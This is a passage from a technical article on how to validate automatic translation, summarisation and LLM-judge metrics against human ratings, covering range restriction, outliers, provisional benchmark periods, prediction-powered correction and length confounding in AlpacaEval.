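The correlation depends on which models the validation includes, so even a validation with many models can mislead. A fairly accurate metric will have a low correlation if all the models are about equally good, and a useless metric can have a high correlation if a single model is much worse than the rest.

### Range restriction and outliers

Suppose that human scores are exact, and that a metric's score for a model is the human score plus a random error with a standard deviation of 3 points. If the human scores have a standard deviation of s points across the models, the correlation to expect is s/√(s² + 9):

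| Spread of human scores (s) | Correlation |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.96 |
| 5 | 0.86 |
| 2 | 0.55 |
| 1 | 0.32 |

The metric is equally accurate in all four rows. Statisticians call this effect range restriction. The low figures are still informative, because an error of 3 points really does matter more when models are only 1 or 2 points apart. The same reasoning converts a correlation r over a wide range of models into the one to expect over a narrower range:

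expected correlation = ur / √(1 − r² + u²r²)

where u is the narrower spread divided by the wider one. A metric with a correlation of 0.90 over a whole leaderboard should have one of about 0.46 on a group of models with a quarter of the spread. If it does much worse than that on a large enough group, its errors are probably larger for those models.

Outliers have the opposite effect, as six invented models show:

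| Model | Human score | Metric score |
|---|---|---|
| F | 30 | 35 |
| G | 70 | 74 |
| H | 72 | 70 |
| I | 74 | 76 |
| J | 76 | 72 |
| K | 78 | 73 |

The Pearson correlation across all six models is 0.98, but without model F it is exactly 0. Among the other five models, the metric orders five of the ten pairs correctly, which is no better than chance. Pairwise accuracy on all six models is 67% because the metric also correctly orders the five pairs that include F, which are easy.

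Adding models doesn't necessarily make the correlation more reliable. Suppose a metric is unrelated to quality among 19 models, and a twentieth is 10 standard deviations below their average on both the metric and quality. The correlation across all 20 is then 0.83, and Fisher's formula gives a reassuring interval of 0.62 to 0.93.

Researchers sometimes widen the range of model quality on purpose. *A Critical Look at Meta-evaluating Summarisation Evaluation Metrics* (Dai, Karimi and Fang, 2024) reports that one set of rated summaries included output from models trained for only 250 steps, to make sure that quality varied. That is reasonable if the metric will be used to catch half-trained models, but if it will be used to compare finished ones, the test is easier than the actual task.

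### Outliers in translation data

Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2020), in *Tangled up in BLEU*, measured the effect of outliers on the metrics in the 2019 WMT competition. They used this test to find them:

1. Find the median human score and each system's distance from it.
2. Take the median of these distances and multiply it by 1.483. For normally distributed scores, the result is close to the standard deviation.
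3. Remove any system whose distance from the median score is more than 2.5 times this result.

In the example with six models, the median score is 73 and the median distance from it is 3, so the unit is 4.4 points and model F is 9.7 units below the median. A test based on the mean and standard deviation would keep F, because F inflates the standard deviation and so falls only 2.0 standard deviations below the mean. The median-based test uses only the human scores, because a system can also look unusual when the metric misjudges it, and removing that system would hide the metric's error.

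The table shows some of the Pearson correlations, first with all systems and then without the outliers. YiSi-2 is a version of YiSi-1 that compares the translation with the source text instead of a reference.

| Language pair | Systems | BLEU | YiSi-1 | YiSi-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–German | 22, then 20 | 0.97, then 0.81 | 0.99, then 0.92 | 0.92, then −0.01 |
| English–Kazakh | 11, then 9 | 0.85, then 0.58 | 0.99, then 0.89 | 0.34, then 0.69 |
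| English–Finnish | 12, then 11 | 0.97, then 0.94 | 0.97, then 0.94 | 0.70, then 0.48 |
| Gujarati–English | 11, then 10 | 0.83, then 0.97 | 0.92, then 1.00 | −0.57, then 0.82 |

For English–German, BLEU looked almost as good as YiSi-1 until the two outliers were removed. YiSi-2's correlation of 0.92 came entirely from the outliers. The correlation without outliers can also mislead. For Gujarati–English, most metrics scored one poor system too high, and leaving it out makes them look better than they were. It is best to report both correlations, and Mathur and colleagues also recommend plotting the metric scores against the human scores.

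Mathur and colleagues also re-examined a result from the organisers of the 2019 competition. For seven of 18 language pairs, the correlation fell towards zero or below as the organisers narrowed the comparison to the best four systems, which suggested that metrics fail on good translations. Mathur and colleagues instead kept the number of systems fixed and moved the group up the ranking one place at a time. For German–English, BLEU had a correlation of 1 on the systems ranked 2nd to 5th and −1 on the top four, although the two groups share three systems. Across language pairs, they found no consistent trend between the correlation and the systems' quality. Range restriction and tiny samples could explain the organisers' result, and there were too few data to show whether metrics are worse at judging strong systems.

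Mathur and colleagues compared BLEU differences with human ratings for 1,362 pairs of systems. When the BLEU difference was significant but below 3 points, human ratings did not differ significantly in more than half of the pairs. For differences of 3 to 5 points, the same was true of about a quarter. Gains of 1 to 2 points, the usual size in published work at the time, matched a real improvement in human ratings only about half the time. When the BLEU difference was not significant, people still clearly preferred one system in half of the pairs.

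Noise in the human ratings may explain some of these failures, since most systems received only 1,500 to 2,500 ratings. Mathur and colleagues found that the five metrics they compared had over half of their mistakes in common. This could be because the metrics share a weakness or because the human verdicts were wrong.

### Pairs with close scores

Removing outliers still leaves many pairs of models that are far apart. *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics* (Deutsch, Dror and Roth, 2022) argues that a validation should copy the way researchers use a metric, and proposes two changes.

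One way to estimate the correlation more precisely is to run the metric on the full test set. People had rated only 100 summaries per system, and researchers validating a metric usually score the same 100. But when they compare systems, they run the metric on all 11,490 test articles. Using all the articles cut the variance of the systems' metric scores by about 99%. It also narrowed the correlation's confidence intervals, which were calculated by resampling only the articles, by an average of 51% on SummEval's expert ratings and 16% on REALSumm, a similar collection with 25 systems. The human scores are now the main source of noise, since system rankings based on human ratings of two random draws of 100 articles had a Kendall correlation of at most about 0.85.

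The second change is to leave out pairs of systems whose metric scores are far apart. In the recent papers that Deutsch and colleagues surveyed, the average gain over earlier systems on this test set was 0.5 points of ROUGE-1. They therefore calculated Kendall's correlation only on pairs with a gap of up to 0.5:

| Pairs | SummEval | REALSumm |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 0.45 | 0.73 |
| ROUGE-1 gap of up to 0.5 | 0.08 | 0.00 |

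Selecting pairs by the metric's gap tests whether a gain of half a point is real, which is what a reader of such a paper wants to know. On this evidence, ROUGE-1 was hardly better than chance. Its respectable overall correlation came mostly from gaps of 5 or 10 points. BERTScore did better, but its correlation on SummEval still fell from 0.77 to 0.42 on the closest fifth of pairs.

The estimates are rough because a fifth of SummEval's pairs is only 24. A correlation of 0.08 means the metric ordered 13 of them correctly and 11 incorrectly. Even if the pairs were independent, the true accuracy could be anywhere from about 35% to 72%. Deutsch and colleagues acknowledge that there were few pairs and that the human ratings may be too noisy to order systems this close. They suggest spending future rating budgets on direct comparisons between similar systems. A metric's developers could then report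 how often people agree with it for score gaps of different sizes.

This matters because people mostly use leaderboards to separate close competitors. A developer wants to know whether a new model beats the current best one, and a buyer usually chooses among the top few. Perlitz and colleagues found the same weakness when they compared benchmarks on neighbouring models. A correlation over the whole leaderboard mostly measures how well the metric ranks pairs of models that are already easy to tell apart.

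### When models differ more in one quality than another

Range restriction can also affect one part of quality but not another. Translation researchers distinguish adequacy (how well a translation conveys the meaning of the source) from fluency (how natural and grammatical it sounds). Suppose a group of systems differ widely in adequacy but are about equally fluent. Their overall human ranking then depends almost entirely on adequacy, so even a metric that measured fluency perfectly would correlate poorly with that ranking.

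In *Feeding Two Birds or Favoring One?*, Shayegh, Peter and colleagues (2025) ranked translation systems separately by adequacy and fluency, using errors that professionals had marked in five WMT datasets from 2023 and 2024. In 26% to 33% of pairs of systems, the more adequate system was the less fluent one. The overall human ranking agreed with the adequacy ranking on 96% of pairs on average, and with the fluency ranking on 76%.

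This could mean that the rating scheme penalizes adequacy errors more heavily. To check, Shayegh and colleagues divided the variation between systems by the variation among each system's own translations. Heavier penalties would increase both and leave the ratio unchanged. The average ratio was 38.5 for adequacy and 7.7 for fluency, so the choice of systems was at least partly responsible.

They then built a more balanced set of artificial systems. One got the most adequate available translation of every passage, another got the second most adequate, and so on. They built others the same way, ranking the translations by fluency. On the real systems, CometKiwi XXL, a trained metric that leans towards adequacy, had the highest pairwise accuracy of 13 metrics. The team's own version of MetricX, also trained, came seventh. On the artificial systems, MetricX came third and CometKiwi XXL came seventh.

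These artificial systems are not very realistic. Shayegh and Kazemi (2026), in *Mind Which Bird You Favour*, point out that sorting translations in this way makes each system's quality unnaturally even, which distorts soft pairwise accuracy. They keep the real systems and give some more weight than others. Their measure of balance is

β = variance of adequacy / (variance of adequacy + variance of fluency)

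where both variances are across systems. For English–German, β was 0.23 in 2021, 0.93 in 2022 and 0.78 in 2024. The test therefore favoured fluency in one year and strongly favoured adequacy in the next, although nobody had decided that it should.

For any achievable target β, the method finds the weights closest to equal that produce it. On the 2023 Chinese–English data, small changes in the weights reordered versions of MetricX and xCOMET, a related trained metric. On the 2024 English–German data, the order barely changed. Shayegh and Kazemi chose these two datasets to illustrate both outcomes, so they don't show which is more common.

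Balancing adequacy and fluency does not make the results stable. Shayegh and Kazemi left out one system at a time from 11 datasets of 12 to 16 systems each and compared the resulting rankings of metrics. The average Kendall correlation between rankings ranged from 0.67 to 0.89, depending on the dataset. At 0.67, about one pair of metrics in six changes order from one ranking to another. Holding β fixed did not solve this instability, and its main cause is unknown. The right value of β also depends on the purpose. A hospital translating drug instructions should give adequacy more weight than a publisher of novels might.

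### Metrics that favour one kind of model

A metric may also score two equally good models differently because they work in different ways. Mathur and colleagues suggest this is one reason BLEU had low correlations on English–German and German–English in most years from 2006 to 2012. Some of the best systems at the time used hand-written grammar rules, and BLEU tended to score these systems too low. BLEU's correlation later rose as such systems became rare, although the metric had hardly changed.

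Kasai, Sakaguchi and colleagues (2021), in *Bidimensional Leaderboards*, tested for a preference between machine and human text. Their leaderboards, called Billboards, rank both text generators and metrics. For each metric, they fitted the equation

metric score = β₀ × (1 for machine text, 0 for human text) + β₁ × human rating + effect of the input + error

The coefficient β₀ (unrelated to the β above) measures how much higher the metric scores machine text than human text with the same rating, in standard deviations of the metric's scores.

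| Metric | Needs a reference | Task | β₀ |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | Yes | Chinese–English translation | 0.62 |
| COMET | Yes | Chinese–English translation | 0.27 |
| COMET-QE | No | Chinese–English translation | 0.13 |
| BLEU | Yes | English–German translation | 0.33 |
| COMET-QE | No | English–German translation | −0.17 |
| CIDEr | Yes | Image captions | 0.43 |
| CLIP-S | No | Image captions | −0.04 |

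Most metrics overrated machine text, especially metrics that count words shared with a reference. Kasai and colleagues think this is because people write more varied text, which reference-based metrics penalise even when the text is good. Metrics without references had smaller coefficients, and COMET-QE slightly underrated machine translations into German. The results for summaries were less clear, partly because the "human" summaries were lists of highlights joined together.

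This bias does not affect the correlation when a validation includes only machine-written text. It became visible when Freitag and colleagues included human text, and it could also become visible with newer models that write more like people.

One unusual model can also lower the correlation between human ratings and a metric fitted to them. Kasai and colleagues combined several metrics into one, fitting the weights on all models but one and testing on the one left out. For summaries, the combination had an output-level correlation of 0.29, well below COMET's 0.41. The main reason was a version of GPT-2 that had not been trained on the usual news data, and the combination beat COMET when that model was excluded.

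LLM judges can have similar preferences. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants*, which used judges that are now old, found good overall agreement with people. But the judges placed every search system built on a language model above "oracle" rankings, while human relevance labels placed the oracle rankings higher. The judges also severely underrated systems that did not use language models.

A correlation over a handful of models is unlikely to reveal such a preference. Han and Kim tested five LLM judges on nine models. Each judge's agreement with the human ranking was consistent with random errors, but too imprecise to rule out systematic ones. Comparing the metric's errors on different kinds of model is a better test because it measures the preference directly.

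### When separating good from bad is enough

For some uses, a metric need only separate good models from bad ones. A developer can use such a metric to notice that a training run has failed, or to discard the worst of 50 versions before paying people to compare the rest. A coarse metric can also track a field's progress over several years. Deutsch and colleagues accept that steady gains in ROUGE probably lead to better summaries, even though many individual gains are not real. A validation for these uses should include weak models, because removing them as outliers would make the metric look less useful than it is.

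A high correlation doesn't guarantee that a metric will detect the next bad model, which may be bad in a new way. YiSi-2 gave a low score to the worst English–German system in 2019 but a very high score to a poor English–Russian one. Its correlation for English–Russian was −0.77, so a developer who used it to discard bad systems could have thrown out good ones. Telling good models from bad ones is also not enough to support a claim of a small improvement or to pick a winner from the top of a leaderboard. Those uses require validation on closely matched models or a direct human comparison.

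## What can be shown before enough models exist

A new benchmark usually comes out with human ratings of only a handful of models, too few for a model-level correlation to validate the metric. Until people have rated more models, the benchmark is in a provisional period, sometimes called a grace period. Developers still have to publish scores during this period. They can collect some kinds of evidence from the first day, but each supports a narrower claim than "this metric ranks models as people do".

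The period should end when the evidence meets certain conditions, not on a fixed date. A year after release, people may have rated 30 more models or none, and if none, the scores are no better supported than at launch. Developers should set the conditions before they see the results. If they recalculate the correlation after each new model and stop as soon as it looks high, they will tend to stop when chance has pushed it above its true value.

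A plausible ranking is weak evidence that a metric is valid. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) describes a new translation metric's scores before any human ratings were available for comparison. FACET ranked strong general-purpose models such as GPT 5.5 near the top and small open models near the bottom, but almost any measure that rises with model size would do the same. Human translations made by post-editing a draft had the best average rank, while those written from scratch ranked near the middle. FACET may give higher scores to polished text. It may also give higher scores to text that resembles machine output, since post-editors usually start from a machine translation. The paper leaves this question to the official evaluation because only human judgements could settle it.

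They also switched off one component of FACET, a consistency check that had changed 10.1% of the scores, and the ranking of the systems stayed the same. The ranking therefore does not depend on that check, but this does not show that the ranking is correct.

### Agreement on a rated sample

Even a few models can produce thousands of outputs, so researchers can compare a metric with human ratings on a large sample. *GenPuzzle* (Zhao, Song and Wang, 2026) does something close to this. In its benchmark, image generators must solve 2,005 visual puzzles, such as mazes and Sudoku, by drawing the solution. A program checks the number grids, and a language model that can read images grades most of the rest by a rubric.

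To choose that judge, the researchers scored images from three generators by hand and compared three candidate judges with the human scores. They compared average scores rather than scores for single images, with one average for each generator on each of 12 types of puzzle, or 36 per judge. They chose the judge with the smallest mean absolute error on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Judge | Mean absolute error | Mean signed error | Pearson |
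|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5.68 | +2.78 | 0.91 |
| GPT-5.5 | 9.37 | +3.52 | 0.83 |
| Qwen3-VL | 23.55 | +18.95 | 0.44 |

Choosing by error was sensible, because a correlation across three generators would have been almost worthless. A judge that ranked them at random would match the human ranking one time in six. Fisher's formula also gives no confidence interval for three generators, because it divides by √(n − 3), which is zero when n = 3.

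The correlation of 0.91 is limited evidence that Gemini judges as people do, because a judge can correlate well with people mainly by agreeing on which puzzles are hard. About 85% of the variance in Gemini's 36 averages lies between types of puzzle, whose averages range from about 5 points for matchstick puzzles to 76 for Sudoku. The 95% interval for Gemini's error, 2.6 to 9.3 points, comes from resampling the types of puzzle, so it covers the same three generators on other puzzles but not a fourth generator.

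The overall scores are better evidence about the ranking:

| Generator | People | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seedream 5.0 Pro | 37.51 | 40.57 | +3.06 |
| Nano Banana 2.0 | 29.69 | 32.37 | +2.68 |
| GPT Image 2 | 26.47 | 29.41 | +2.94 |

Gemini scored all three generators about 3 points higher than people did, so it ranked them correctly and got the gaps between them nearly right. But it might overrate a fourth generator by 10 points if that generator drew convincing pictures of illegal moves. Results for single types of puzzle are also less reliable, because they keep errors that cancel out in the overall score. For example, Nano Banana leads Seedream by 0.7 points on visual proofs, much less than the average error of 5.68 points.

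Zhao and colleagues claim reliable trends, but not reliable scores for single images, and they send ambiguous images to a person. They do not say how many more generators people would have to rate before the ranking counted as validated.

Comparing the judge's verdicts with people's on single outputs would also check whether the judge makes the same kinds of mistake with every model, which determines whether its ranking can be trusted. This check takes many ratings. Suppose people find 40 wrong images from each of two generators, and the judge passes 12 of the first generator's and 20 of the second's. The difference is 20 percentage points, but its 95% interval runs from −1 to 41. With 160 wrong images from each and the same rates, the interval would be 9 to 31, and the developers would know that the judge favours the second generator. A finding of no difference would apply only to the two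 generators tested.

### Planted errors

Developers can also damage good outputs in a known way and check that the score falls. This needs no human ratings if the damage is obvious enough for everyone to agree on it.

Ryan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AutoMetrics*, combined this test with one on harmless edits. Their software builds a metric for a new task from fewer than 100 human ratings by weighting LLM judges and existing metrics. To test the result, they had a language model devise ways of making outputs worse, and they also made edits that should not matter, such as rewording or swapping in synonyms. They calculated

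sensitivity = share of damaged outputs that score lower than the original

stability = 1 − average size of the change in score after a harmless edit

A metric needs both sensitivity and stability, because a useless metric can have either one alone. A metric that lowered its score after every edit would be perfectly sensitive, and one that gave everything the same score would be perfectly stable.

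On three tasks (simplifying sentences, answering chat requests and planning trips), the metrics' sensitivity to planted errors was between 81.0% and 97.8%, compared with 50% for guessing. With Qwen3-32B as the underlying model, however, their Kendall correlations with human ratings of ordinary outputs from the same tasks were 0.32 to 0.37. Missing planted errors is a good reason to reject a metric, but detecting them is a weak reason to accept it because they tend to be cruder than the differences between real outputs.

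The test is more informative if the damage comes in doses. The organisers of the 2025 WMT translation competition worried that CometKiwi-XL, which reads the source text but no reference, might reward systems for copying the source instead of translating it. Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, report its scores for reference translations in which they replaced the opening part with source text:

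| Share of source text | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.55 |
| 25% | 0.46 |
| 50% | 0.38 |
| 75% | 0.32 |
| All | 0.23 |

The score falls at every step. Deleting the opening part lowered it by about the same amount (to 0.46, 0.41 and 0.33), so copied text adds little or nothing to a CometKiwi-XL score. This result resolves only one concern about one metric. CometKiwi-XL was also part of the competition's automatic ranking, which was badly wrong for other reasons.

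Before anyone has rated a system, a developer can test how much a metric's ranking depends on the references by adding errors to them. *REBEAL* (2026) ranked nine translation systems with clean references and then with references containing one of seven kinds of error. For five kinds, no more than 2 of the 36 pairs of systems changed order. Swapping the names of people, places or other entities reversed 8 pairs for chrF and BERTScore, and 2 or 3 for the trained metrics xCOMET-XXL and MetricX-24-XXL. References in the wrong language hardly changed chrF's ranking but shifted those of the trained metrics. Such a test shows which errors would change the ranking, but not whether the ranking with clean references matches the one people would give.

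### Extra systems

Developers who have too few models can make more by using checkpoints (versions of a model saved during training), damaging a model's outputs to create a worse "system", or mixing the outputs of two models. These add points to the correlation, but much less information than the same number of independent models would.

Mixing the outputs of existing models to create more systems adds the least evidence. If a mixed system takes half its outputs at random from model A and half from model B, its average human and metric scores will each be about halfway between those of A and B. On a plot of human score against metric score, every mixture of A and B therefore lies on the straight line between them, apart from sampling noise. Two models and eight mixtures would give ten points and a Pearson correlation close to 1 or −1, whatever the metric.

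Damaged outputs widen the range artificially, as outliers do. If three models are within a few points of each other on both scales, adding a damaged version of each that loses 30 points brings the correlation close to 1, even if the metric ranks the real models in the wrong order.

Checkpoints are more realistic, but any score that rises during training will correlate with human ratings, just as any score that rose with model size would have in the Llama 2 study. People also have to rate each checkpoint, and it might be more useful to have them rate a model from another developer instead.

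Ryan and colleagues ran into a related problem when they built a metric for an airline customer-service agent. They ran the agent eight times on each of 25 tasks, for a total of 200 runs. Their software selected five metrics, then dropped two that had negative weights. They attribute this to the small number of tasks, which leads metrics to begin picking up peculiarities of the data. They warn that generating more synthetic data from limited sources can produce metrics that reflect these peculiarities instead of quality.

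A set of bad checkpoints is the right test of whether a metric will detect a failed training run. But the developer should report the correlation with and without these extra systems, and leave them out when counting how many models people have rated.

### Correcting each model's score

Human ratings can also correct a metric's score directly. This doesn't require the metric to be valid, and it works with a single model. The method is prediction-powered inference, which combines a small rated sample with a large unrated one:

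corrected score = λ × (average metric score on unrated outputs) + average over rated outputs of (human score − λ × metric score)

With λ = 1, the first term is the metric's score and the second is its average error. Suppose a metric passes 70% of a model's unrated outputs. On 200 outputs that people have also rated, the metric passes 72% and people pass 64%. The metric's pass rate is 8 points too high on these outputs, so the corrected estimate is 70 + (64 − 72), or 62%.

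This works even for a badly biased metric, because the bias enters both terms with opposite signs and cancels on average. But the rated outputs have to be a random sample. If people rated only the outputs that looked doubtful, the 8 points would be the metric's error on doubtful outputs only.

Combining the metric with human ratings gives a more precise estimate of the pass rate than the human ratings alone. Suppose that people passed 64% of a random sample of 200 outputs and that another 5,000 outputs are unrated. Suppose also that the metric and the raters disagreed on 32 of the 200, with 24 passed only by the metric and 8 only by people. The 95% interval is then ±6.7 points for the human ratings alone and ±5.6 for the corrected estimate. By chance, the metric passed slightly more of the rated outputs (72%) than of the unrated ones (70%), and the correction allows for that difference.

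The factor λ sets how much weight the metric gets. The value that makes the estimate most precise is

λ = covariance of human and metric scores / [(1 + L/U) × variance of metric scores]

where L is the number of rated outputs and U the number of unrated ones. In the example this gives 0.66, an estimate of 62.7% and an interval of ±5.1 points. For a metric unrelated to human ratings, λ would be about 0, and the estimate would simply be the human average. A useless metric therefore does little harm if the rated sample is large enough to estimate λ well.

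Developers should correct each model's score with ratings of that model's own outputs. Applying one model's 8-point correction to another would assume that the metric is equally lenient with both, which nobody knows during the provisional period. Suppose that the metric passes 66% of a second model's unrated outputs, and that on 200 rated ones it passes 65% and people pass 67%. The corrected score is 68%, which puts the second model 6 points ahead of the first, although the metric alone put it behind. That lead would still be within the margin of error if both estimates were about as precise as in the example.

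### How many ratings a metric saves

Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, applied the method to comparing two translation systems. For each source text, they replaced the single human score in the formula with the difference between the two systems' human scores, and the single metric score with the difference between their metric scores. The result estimates how much better people would rate one system than the other.

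How much the metric helps depends on the correlation r between the two sets of differences. With the best λ, the variance of the estimate is

(variance of human differences / L) × [1 − r² × U/(L + U)]

The part before the brackets is the variance with human ratings alone. If there are far more unrated than rated texts, U/(L + U) is close to 1 and the expression in brackets is about 1 − r², or 0.64 for a correlation of 0.6. The metric's differences account for 36% of the variance in the human differences, and averaging over the unrated texts makes the noise in that part negligible. Only the other 64% depends on the small rated sample. Since variance is inversely proportional to the number of rated texts, 64 rated texts with the metric give the same variance as 100 without it.

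The variance falls by less when unrated texts are scarce. With 200 rated and 800 unrated texts, the same correlation reduces it by only 29%. The reduction also shrinks quickly for weaker metrics, because it depends on the square of the correlation. With plentiful unrated texts, a correlation of 0.8 reduces the variance by 64%, and a correlation of 0.3 reduces it by 9%.

Gao and colleagues average r² over all pairs of systems and call the result the Prediction-Powered Saving Ratio. A ratio of 0.4 means that a metric can replace about 40% of the human ratings in a typical comparison without loss of precision. Researchers can calculate it from rated outputs of a few systems, so it is useful for a new benchmark. But it does not measure agreement, because squaring removes the sign. A metric with a correlation of −0.6 saves as many ratings as one with 0.6, although using it alone could reverse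 the ranking.

The researchers tested the method on six WMT datasets from 2022 to 2024, each with 11 to 17 systems and more than 1,000 texts that people had rated. They treated the difference between systems in the full data as the true difference, drew 20 to 200 texts as the rated sample and 800 as the unrated one, and repeated this 1,000 times for each sample size. GEMBA, an LLM judge, gave very narrow confidence intervals when used alone, but only about 30% of them contained the true difference. The corrected intervals contained it close to 95% of the time and were still narrower than those from human ratings alone. Corrections with BLEU narrowed the intervals, but much less than corrections with MetricX.

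On the Czech–Ukrainian data, a test using only uncorrected MetricX scores on 880 texts was less likely to detect some real differences than a test using just 80 human ratings per system. The corrected test was consistently better than the human-only test, though not by much.

The corrected estimate varies less when people rate the same texts for both systems. When the researchers used different texts for each, its variance rose by 11% to 167% on average, depending on the dataset.

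The saving ratio also separated metrics better than other model-level measures did. On the 2022 English–German data, 412 of 465 pairs of metrics differed significantly under the saving ratio, compared with 306 under soft pairwise accuracy and 196 under Kendall. Its ranking of metrics was also the most stable when the researchers used fewer texts. However, that ranking resembled those from output-level measures more than those from model-level ones, so Gao and colleagues do not offer the saving ratio as a replacement for the older measures. A metric that saves many ratings doesn't necessarily rank models well without them.

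With few rated texts, the standard test, which assumes a normal distribution, could produce false positives more than the nominal 5% of the time. A version that randomly flips the signs of the differences was more reliable, although it assumes that the differences are distributed symmetrically. Gao and colleagues estimate λ from the same ratings as the interval, which can make the interval too narrow, and they do not model disagreement between raters. All six datasets consist of translations, so the size of the saving for other kinds of text is unknown.

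### WMT25's preliminary ranking

Before the human ratings for the 2025 WMT competition arrived, Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025) published automatic results for 32 language pairs in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems*, so that participants could use them in their own papers. They warned on the first page that the ranking might favour systems that use metrics to choose among several candidate translations, and said that human evaluation would supersede it.

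For most language pairs, the score, called AutoRank, combined five metrics: two LLM judges, CometKiwi-XL, and two trained metrics that use a reference. The organisers put all five on a common scale and averaged them. They hoped a mixture would be harder to exploit, but noted that trained metrics often correlate with one another and that some participants might have trained their systems on the same kind of LLM judge.

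People then rated systems for 16 of the pairs. Shy-hunyuan-MT, a 7-billion-parameter system, had come first in AutoRank for 15 of them. In the human ranking, its range of plausible ranks included first place for only two, English–Italian and English–Korean. Gemini 2.5 Pro was in the top group for 14. Shy-hunyuan-MT's developers had used metrics closely related to two of those in AutoRank as the training signal, and Kocmi and colleagues suggest that this explains the difference between its AutoRank and human results.

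AutoRank's good results for Czech–Ukrainian would not have predicted its poor results for English–Egyptian Arabic. For Czech–Ukrainian, it ordered 127 of 152 pairs of systems (84%) as people did, leaving out ties and the human translation. For English–Egyptian Arabic, it got 60 of 150 right (40%), which is worse than guessing. In that language pair, people gave Shy-hunyuan-MT 3.2 points out of 100 and GPT-4.1 77.0. Many systems had written Modern Standard Arabic instead of the Egyptian variety, an error that metrics without a reference would probably miss.

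The organisers did well to say in advance what would end the provisional period. Professional or otherwise qualified annotators would rate about 18 systems per language pair, and their ranking would replace the automatic one. The organisers did not set a level of agreement with the annotators that AutoRank had to reach, and did not need to, because they were not asking anyone to rely on it afterwards.

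But they also used AutoRank to decide which systems people would rate. They took the eight highest-ranked systems from the category for smaller, open models and filled the remaining places with the highest-ranked of the others. In most language pairs, about 20 systems received no human ratings, so their provisional AutoRank ranking remained the official one. Selecting systems this way also weakens any later validation, because the data may be missing a good system that the metrics scored too low.

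WMT changed both practices in its plans for 2026. The organisers announced that they would release no preliminary automatic results and would have people evaluate all submitted systems except obviously broken ones, possibly with limits if there were too many submissions. This avoids the problem for competitions that have the resources to do it. A benchmark that accepts new models every week can't wait for a yearly round of human ratings, so it needs a way to label its scores in the meantime.

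### Ending the provisional period

What developers may claim depends on the evidence they have:

| Evidence so far | Reasonable claim | Claim to avoid |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors only | The metric detects these errors at this rate | It ranks models correctly |
| Rated outputs from a few models | The metric's errors on these models' outputs are this large | Its errors on a new model will be similar |
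| Every model's score corrected with its own ratings | People would give these models about these scores, within the stated intervals | The metric can score the next model without ratings |
| Enough rated models, and all conditions met | The metric ranks similar new models with at least this accuracy | It works for very different models, or its scores are literally true |

Three conditions should hold before the period ends. There must be enough independent models, and several versions from one developer count as less than several models. The spread of the models' ratings must suit the intended use. If the metric will be used to separate the leading models, a good share of the rated models must be about as close together as the leaders are. Finally, the lower end of the confidence interval for agreement must reach a level that the developers chose in advance.

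A benchmark's developers could state the validation rule at release. For example, scores might remain provisional until people have rated 12 models from at least eight developers, with half the models within 5 points of the best. The metric would pass if the lower end of the interval for pairwise accuracy were at least 80%. By the approximation for Kendall's correlation, it would have to order 60 of the 66 pairs as people do. With 20 models, 169 of 190 pairs would be enough. The benchmark's developers should also say when they will check, for instance at 12, 20 and 30 models, and require slightly more at each check to allow for the repeated attempts.

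The same rule should define the metric as having failed if the upper end of the interval falls below 80%. Rating more models is then unlikely to change the result, and the developers should replace the metric or keep correcting every score with human ratings. If people never rate enough models, the scores stay provisional.

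## Errors that a high correlation can hide

A metric can correlate strongly with human ratings without measuring quality, if it measures something that usually accompanies quality. Statisticians call such a feature a confounder, and for written answers the best-known one is length. In this invented example, the metric gives one point for every ten words and ignores everything else:

| Model | Average length in words | Human score | Metric score |
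|---|---|---|---|
| L | 100 | 50 | 10 |
| M | 200 | 60 | 20 |
| N | 300 | 65 | 30 |
| P | 400 | 75 | 40 |
| Q | 500 | 80 | 50 |

The Pearson correlation between the last two columns is 0.99, because in this sample the longer answers are also the better ones. Suppose the developer of model L tells it to pad its answers to 600 words. People still give it 50, but the metric gives it 60 and ranks it first, and the correlation across the five models drops to −0.07. If longer answers had also been better in a larger validation sample, the extra data would only have narrowed the confidence interval around 0.99.

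### Holding the suspected feature fixed

To test for a confounder, researchers can ask how well the metric agrees with people when the feature does not vary. The partial correlation estimates this from three ordinary correlations:

partial correlation = (a − bc) / √[(1 − b²)(1 − c²)]

where a is the correlation between the metric and people, b between the metric and the feature, and c between people and the feature. Suppose that human scores correlate at 0.80 with length, and that two metrics both correlate at 0.76 with human scores. The first metric correlates at 0.95 with length, so its partial correlation is 0: length accounts for all of its agreement with people. The second correlates at 0.60 with length and has a partial correlation of 0.58, so it must also be picking up something else that people value.

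Partial correlation works for any suspected confounder. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (Aledhari, Aledhari and colleagues, 2026) tested whether eight chatbots did badly on the same questions only because some questions were hard. Holding each question's average difficulty fixed lowered the mean correlation between the chatbots only from 0.90 to 0.84. That calculation used 62 questions. The estimate is much less precise in a model-level validation with ten models, where a partial correlation of 0.58 has a 95% interval of about −0.13 to 0.90.

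Regression adjustment estimates what each model would have scored if a feature such as answer length had been equal across models. Matching needs no formula because it compares only answers of similar length, but it fails if one model nearly always writes more than the others. The most direct test is to change only the feature, for example by padding an answer, and have people and the metric score both versions.

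All of these tests require someone to suspect the right feature. They can also overcorrect. A longer answer may deserve a higher score because it includes a step that the others left out, and holding length fixed removes some of that difference in score.

### AlpacaEval and the length of answers

AlpacaEval began as a tool for developing a single chatbot and became a public leaderboard. Each model answers 805 instructions, and a judge based on GPT-4 Turbo compares each answer with one from a baseline model, also GPT-4 Turbo. The score is a win rate, the average probability that the judge prefers the model's answer. The developers knew that the judge favored long answers but did not correct for this at first, because people had shown a similar preference in their data.

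*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) measured how much this mattered by telling models to be either as concise or as detailed as possible. The table also shows the effect on the corrected win rate that the paper proposed.

| Model | Original win rate, from concise to detailed | Corrected win rate, from concise to detailed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (the baseline) | 22.9% to 64.3% | 41.9% to 51.6% |
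| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4% to 23.2% | 21.6% to 33.8% |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2% to 24.4% | 18.2% to 30.3% |

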